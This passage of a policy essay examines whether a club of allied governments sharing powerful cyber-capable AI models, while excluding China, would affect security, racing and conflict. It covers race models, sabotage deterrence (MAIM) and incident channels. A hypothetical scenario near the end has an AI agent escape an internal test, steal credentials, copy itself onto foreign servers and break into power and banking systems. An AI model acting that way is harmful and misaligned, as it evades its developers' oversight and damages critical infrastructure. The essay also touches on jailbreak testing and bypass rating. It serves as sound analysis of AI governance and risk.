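| A poor country | Resale of access to criminals or a rival | Weak systems that attackers can use as a way into richer ones |

The case for exclusion is clearest for China, at least with Mythos 5, and weakest for close allies. American forces and banks rely on allied networks, so a security flaw in a German telephone company can put them at risk. Allies could also retaliate by withholding machinery that American chip designers need, some of which Japan and the Netherlands control.

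A poor country usually has much less to bargain with and is unlikely to build a rival model. Its government may also have few people who can repair the hundreds of flaws a model might find, so access would do little good without money and staff. Trump's June order addresses the same problem inside the United States by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, but nobody has a similar duty to help a rural hospital in a country like Malawi.

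Weak security in a poor country can also endanger other countries. In February 2016, hackers broke into Bangladesh's central bank and sent false payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept some of its reserves. They tried to take nearly $1 billion and stole $81 million. The FBI later blamed North Korea. The New York bank's computers worked as intended, but its customer's weak security allowed the theft.

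### Sharing the patches but not the model

Members could withhold a dangerous model from other countries and still share patches for the flaws it finds. Trump's order created a clearinghouse, which the White House launched in July, where companies and agencies work together to find and confirm flaws and decide which patches are most urgent. It serves American systems first, but its patches for software also used abroad will protect foreign users once the software's makers publish them.

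The club could go further by telling every member's cybersecurity agency about a serious flaw at the same time. A smaller group could prepare the patch in secret, and outsiders would receive it on the day of publication with simple installation instructions. Helping poorer countries install patches quickly might prevent more attacks than giving them a model.

Foreign governments would have a good reason to be suspicious, because the NSA helps run the clearinghouse and also breaks into foreign computers. WannaCry showed what can happen when an agency keeps a flaw for its own use and then loses control of it. The offer would be more believable if a rule required the clearinghouse to share every serious flaw in widely used software within a fixed time, though American intelligence agencies would probably want exceptions.

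Patch-sharing also doesn't help software that nobody has searched for flaws. Members could run a scanning service for such software. A country would send in the code of its hospital system and get back a list of flaws and suggested repairs, without access to the model. British officials have used frontier AI in two pilots to find over 1,000 potential flaws in government systems, according to NDTV Profit. People still had to check and repair them, which is the slow part. The service might suit Kenya, but China would be very unlikely to send its port software to a service run by its rivals, because the results would show them where to attack.

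### Testing under supervision

An outside institute could test a model on the developer's computers, with staff from the host country watching and a record of every request. The testers wouldn't receive the weights, and the host could end the session if they started looking for flaws in a real company's network. The British arrangement already shows that a government can give a foreign institute useful access before release. Giving American officials a fixed period to look first, perhaps two weeks, would protect US systems and let the ally know when its turn would come.

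Chinese testers would need narrower limits. They might examine a safeguarded model such as Fable 5, looking only for ways to make it help with attacks. If they reported one, Anthropic could fix it, making users everywhere safer. They might keep their best discovery to themselves, but the host could reduce that risk by using a version the developer already plans to release, since Chinese testers could try the same methods on it a few weeks later through disguised accounts.

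Each side would also learn from the other's questions, because a request about a particular kind of attack could reveal what the testers' government knows or fears. The two countries would probably have to begin with routine tests that neither minds explaining.

### Sharing results without access

A government could instead run the tests itself and publish its findings. This carries the least risk of helping an attacker, because the report can leave out the method. It also requires the most trust from readers. CAISI's favourable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards may well be correct, but a reader in Brussels who sees only the opinion can't tell which attacks CAISI tried.

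A common scale for rating bypasses, or jailbreaks, would help, and Anthropic is working on one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how hard it is to discover. The June bypass would probably have scored low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same work. But it might have scored high on ease of use, since by Anthropic's account it consisted mainly of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The government and Anthropic could have agreed on those facts and still disagreed about which mattered more, but allies could at least have seen from the scores what the disagreement was about.

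The companies that write this scale would also be judged by it, so governments should set the scores that trigger a warning or a ban. Outsiders could then check part of the result. For example, if someone shared the tasks from the Amazon report with Chinese officials after the software's makers had fixed the flaws, the officials could test whether Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5.

The host could also let outsiders write some of the questions. A foreign institute would send CAISI a test and try it on models the institute already has. CAISI would run the test on the new model and return the score. An unexpectedly low score on easy questions would suggest a problem with the test or the report. The institute would still have to trust CAISI to run the right model, unless an observer from a country both sides trusted was present.

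## Whether exclusion makes races and conflict more likely

A government that can't examine a rival's best model has to guess what the rival will do with it. If it fears the worst, it may tell its own developers to hurry, or try to damage the rival's project. Excluding China could therefore make everyone less safe, even if the members of the club only want to defend themselves.

### The security dilemma

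Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. One state arms because it feels unsafe. Its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are for defence, so it arms too, and the first state ends up less safe than before.

American missile defence seems to have encouraged Russia to develop new weapons. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Russian defences against nuclear missiles, because it wanted a shield against countries such as North Korea. But a country with a very good shield could also launch a nuclear attack with less fear of retaliation. Russia has worked on weapons that could get around a shield, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself over long distances. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International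 Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks Russian worries about the shield and the American withdrawal contributed to this work.

Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for the two look the same. It isn't clear yet whether AI will favour attackers, but it does make preparations for attack and defence hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws for repair can also find them for attack. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that military and civilian AI often work identically, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to distinguish them.

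Suppose the members share Mythos 5 among themselves to protect their power grids from Chinese hackers. Chinese officials would see several rival governments, some with skilled hackers of their own, receive a model that could find ways into Chinese grids. Even purely defensive use would worry them, because members with secure networks could attack China with less fear of a cyberattack in return. China might respond by stockpiling software flaws and rushing to build an equivalent model. The members would take this as proof that they were right to exclude China.

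Fearon thinks that hacking could make peace slightly more likely if both sides were about equally good at it, since neither could trust its own weapons to work. The danger would come if only one side could clear intruders from its own systems while disabling the other's communications. He doesn't know whether that is realistic, but a club that shares its best models and withholds them from China is trying to create this kind of advantage.

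### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of what rivalry does to caution. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability between 0 and µ, drawn at random, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is

score = capability − safety

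The team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The parameter µ is how much skill counts compared with taking risks. When µ is small, a team gains more from skipping precautions than from skill.

The model also includes enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. So a team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

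Take two teams that know each other's capabilities: the club at 0.9 and China at 0.5, so that the club leads by 0.4. China can still win, but only if its safety is more than 0.4 below the club's. If the club chooses a safety level s, overtaking is worth just under s − 0.4 to China, and letting the club win is worth s × (1 − e). China therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s ≤ lead ÷ e

With an enmity of 0.5, the highest safety level the club can choose without giving China a reason to race is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. At that level, China would get 0.4 whether it overtook the club or held back. If the club raised its safety level to 0.9, China would get 0.5 by overtaking and 0.45 by holding back, so it would race, and the club would have to lower its safety level to stay ahead. With an enmity of 1, the highest safety level the club can sustain is only 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises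 from 20% to 60%.

Exclusion can change both the club's lead and the enmity between the club and China. Suppose chip controls increase the lead from 0.4 to 0.6, but China's resentment raises enmity from 0.5 to 1. The club's safety level then falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 40%. In this model, exclusion makes the winner more careful only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

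Armstrong and colleagues also gave formulas for the average risk across all possible capabilities. With µ set at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
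| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skip precautions. This result may not apply to inspections under an agreement, since the model's teams can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust could let real teams agree to be more careful, and they warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build. But until the club has an agreement to slow down, the result gives it a reason not to reveal exactly how close a race is.

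In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps comes to the opposite conclusion about secrecy. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when governments don't know what their rivals can do and may miscalculate, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, however, in effect argues that speed itself is the danger, because companies already cut corners when they compete. Openness could reduce the risk of war that worries Kreps and still increase the risk of accidents that Armstrong and colleagues calculated.

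### Fewer racers, but perhaps more enmity

A club could reduce the number of racers. When everyone's capabilities are known, merging five teams with an enmity of 0.5 into two cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. But if the merger raises the enmity between the two to 1, the risk stays at 67%.

Forming a club would not make the G7 countries one team, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete. To get the benefit in the model, members would have to hold all their companies to the same level of safety. Sharing access could at least give France or Canada less reason to build its own frontier AI model. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* points out that bans push allies towards alternatives, so a club that rationed access among its own members could end up with more racers.

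Enmity (e) depends partly on what China expects to happen if it loses the race. A Chinese official who had read Amodei's plan for military superiority might put e close to 1. A believable promise of medicines, energy technology and security for countries that come second would lower e.

Armstrong and colleagues' model is more useful for showing how a longer lead and greater enmity can cancel each other out than for forecasting. Its percentages aren't forecasts because it assumes a single finish line and one chance of disaster, while real developers release new AI systems every few months and can learn from small accidents.

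Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, look at the earlier decision of whether to race at all. They compare their own view with what they take to be the usual view among supporters of racing. The figures only rank how good each outcome is for one country.

| View and choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Usual view: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Usual view: race | 4 | 2 |
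| Their view: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Their view: race | 3 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the usual view that a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. They think the winner might not be able to dominate anyone, and that two racing countries would face much more danger. By their figures, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

Holding back is still risky under their figures, because a country never does worse by racing and does better by racing if its rival races. To hold back, a country needs some confidence that its rival will too. They argue that racing destroys this confidence and can therefore provoke the rival into racing as well. In July 2025 they saw little sign that a race had begun, since governments were investing little in frontier models and researchers still moved between countries. But that was before most of the restrictions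 of 2026.

China may also be content to come second. Karl Mueller, of RAND, suggests in Kreps and colleagues' collection that Beijing might let the Americans reach AGI first, collect what it can of their research, and then use the technology more effectively. A country with this plan has no reason to attack its rival's laboratories. But the plan works only if China can follow. If the club stops distillation, smuggling and the renting of compute, China may decide it has to race or slow the club down.

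### The sabotage argument

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments would sabotage a rival that tried to dominate AI, and that the threat of this could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The argument has four steps:

1. The first state to control superintelligence could dominate all the others.
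2. The others would not trust its promises, so they would regard its project as a threat to their survival.
3. They could damage the project by secret tampering, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by firing missiles at data centres.
4. Each government would expect this and would therefore not try to get superintelligence alone.

Much of the criticism concerns the theory's first step. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage while the United States and China are only months apart. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the theory, answering that AI systems could begin to do AI research without people. Progress might then become so fast that a few months' lead would be decisive.

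Governments would also have to recognise a dangerous project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that they could miss a breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for one and attack for no reason. Satellites would be little help because they can't show what a data centre is computing. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes a related assumption, that outsiders can detect some level of capability and stop a rival from passing it.

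Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage could delay progress but not stop it, because better methods and chips would eventually let developers do without the large data centres that make good targets. Better security could also make the threat of sabotage more dangerous. If AI systems repaired flaws so quickly that secret tampering and cyberattacks stopped working, a frightened government could attack only with missiles. A threat also deters only leaders who know about it and believe it, and governments haven't agreed on what would provoke an attack.

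Mueller points out that an attacker that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation, and that some cyberattacks cost so little that even a small chance of success makes them worth trying. A country losing the race might also accept damage to its own laboratories in return for greater damage to the leader's.

These criticisms suggest that MAIM would be a poor way to keep the peace. They are much weaker evidence that a frightened government wouldn't try sabotage, because cheap, deniable attacks would be tempting even if threatening them deterred nobody.

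Exclusion would probably increase the temptation to attack. It is meant to lengthen the members' lead, and it leaves Chinese officials with less direct knowledge of what the newest models can do. Mueller lists reassurance, for instance through openness or technology-sharing agreements, as one of three ways to prevent such attacks, and a club that excluded China would give up much of its ability to provide it.

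The other two ways are protection and the threat of retaliation. A club can help with protection. If members spread data centres and backup copies across several countries, an attacker would find it harder to cripple them all. But a data centre in Canada that helped the United States stay ahead could become a target.

An exclusive club would also have trouble using force to impose limits. According to MIRI, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international halt whose signatories would bomb a rogue data centre even in a country outside the agreement. If the club did this to China, it would be attacking a nuclear power over a rule China had never accepted.

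### Does China's organisation compete with the club?

Exclusion can also divide the institutions that might prevent such a conflict. In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), Julia Morse and Robert Keohane described "competitive regime creation", in which a coalition dissatisfied with an existing institution founds a new one to challenge it. The founders can be members of the old institution or outsiders, but the new institution's rules or practices must conflict with the old ones or significantly change them.

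China has already started a rival institution in finance. It proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013, after years of complaining about its small share of votes in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined as founding members, while the United States and Japan stayed out. The bank has since financed projects jointly with the World Bank, so rival institutions can cooperate.

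Guey and colleagues see the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a case of competitive regime creation. It meets most of the definition:

| Condition | Does WAICO meet it? |
|---|---|
| A coalition dissatisfied with existing institutions | Yes for China; many other signatories may simply want training and technology |
| A new institution | Yes, since July 2026 |
| Different practices | Yes: any state can join, and a two-thirds vote can replace consensus |
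| Rules that conflict with the old ones | Not so far; a country can join WAICO and also follow the G7's Hiroshima code |

If WAICO fills a gap, as Guey and colleagues argue, it isn't challenging a body that already does the same work. Countries that have signed up with both camps, such as Kazakhstan, may see the two as complementary. WAICO would fit the theory better if it adopted safety tests that contradicted the G7's, or asked its members not to use G7 standards.

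The exclusions of 2026 probably weren't the original cause of WAICO, because China proposed it in July 2025. China had also published an initiative with similar aims in October 2023, the month the G7 adopted the Hiroshima code. The events of 2026 may still have helped China recruit members.

Guey and colleagues cite 2020 research by Peter Cihon and others, which found that fragmented governance has drawbacks but also lets competing institutions experiment. Fragmentation becomes dangerous when the camps need to share facts quickly and have no way to do so. In that case, the G7 and WAICO would form a divided regime, in which rival powers back separate rules and institutions with no common check between them.

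### One attack, with half the evidence on each side

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes during an internal test. It steals the password to servers that a Chinese shipping company rents in Malaysia and copies itself onto them. It then uses those servers to break into a Japanese electricity company and a Chinese state bank.

Japanese investigators trace the attack to servers rented by a Chinese company. Engineers at the bank find code that looks like an American model wrote it. Each government's best clue points to the other side. The Americans have the test records that would show nobody ordered the attack, and the Chinese shipping company knows that someone stole its password.

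Before looking at the code, Chinese officials might put the chance of an American operation at 20%. If American-looking code is six times as likely in an American operation as in any other kind of break-in, the odds change from 20:80 to 120:80, and their estimate rises to 60%. Japanese officials could reach the same estimate for a Chinese operation.

Now suppose the Chinese officials learn that the same program hit a Japanese electricity company that night. The United States has little reason to black out an ally, so this might be ten times as likely if nobody ordered the attack as if the United States did. The odds that the United States ordered it become 120:800, a probability of 13%. If the officials partly distrust the news and treat it as only twice as likely, the probability still falls to 43%.

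| Time | Without a channel | With a working channel |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 6 a.m. | Both sides find clues that point to the other | The same |
| 8 a.m. | Each keeps its losses secret | Beijing calls Washington, and both learn that the other camp has been hit |
| Noon | Each side's hackers search the other's networks for proof, and the other side detects them | The developer recognises its agent and sends a digital fingerprint of the program |
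| Evening | Each side removes the copies it can find, but others spread again | Both sides search for the same program and ask the Malaysian provider to shut down the servers |
| Wednesday | Ministers discuss retaliation | Ministers argue about compensation |

The most useful message in the example is "we were hit too", which reveals no secrets about how either side builds or tests its models. The channel also helps engineers contain the agent, since neither side can find every copy alone.

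The channel that the United States and China announced in September might not cover this case. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. A break-in at one bank might not seem serious enough until the agent had spread. Japan's evidence would also have to reach China through the United States. And the developer might not recognise its own agent in time, as the Hugging Face breach suggests.

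A government could also sabotage a rival and blame a runaway agent. The fingerprint would prove where the program came from, but not whether anyone had ordered the attack. Officials would be more likely to believe a rival's claim that an incident was accidental if the two countries had already exchanged honest reports about many smaller accidents, and less likely if both sides expected sabotage.

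### Why exclusion might not lead to conflict

A large enough lead could end the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, once the lead is at least as large as the enmity between the teams, the leader can take full precautions without falling behind, and the follower has nothing to gain by skipping them. A club that got far ahead could therefore be both cautious and secure. The difficult period would come earlier, while China could see the lead growing and still had time to respond.

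Fearon doubts that even AGI could let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every missile the rival launched. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads among decoys, and it could never rehearse the whole operation. North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy. By the same logic, China could fall far behind in AI and still be able to deter an attack.

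If Fearon is right, exclusion is less dangerous than the theory of sabotage suggests, but also less valuable, because a lead in AI wouldn't give the democracies the military dominance that Amodei expects. But leaders might not agree with Fearon. Mueller stresses that governments act on what they believe about a technology, and Brundage warns that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

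The Cold War shows that two hostile blocs can coexist for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles and avoided a nuclear war. A supporter of the club can fairly argue that the world can be stable without China as a member.

But the rules that helped most were agreements between the blocs. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages, and the two governments set up a hotline the next year. In 1972 they agreed on how their warships should behave near each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of the same year kept each side vulnerable to the other, so neither could expect to attack safely. This precedent supports a club that leaves China out but negotiates with it. It gives less support to a club that seeks a lead so large that China can't threaten it.

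### Making exclusion less threatening

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience is the easiest of these for a club to start without China. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race, make the AI industry harder to disrupt, and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons. If club members could survive a surprise, they would have less reason to rush or to strike first.

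The security dilemma would remain as long as Beijing couldn't tell a defensive system from an offensive one. Members could prioritize spare power supplies and offline backups over sharing models that can also be used for attacks, because neither can be used to break into Chinese computer systems. They could also share a version of a model that suggests repairs but refuses to write attack code, although Chinese officials would need a way to check that it refused.

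Vaynman and Volpe would go further and form an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance through special hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, because governments could pay more for approved systems and keep unapproved ones out of their markets. The cartel would also be a club, but it would work badly without China, because a standard that only members followed wouldn't help them recognise Chinese military systems, though it might help China recognise theirs.
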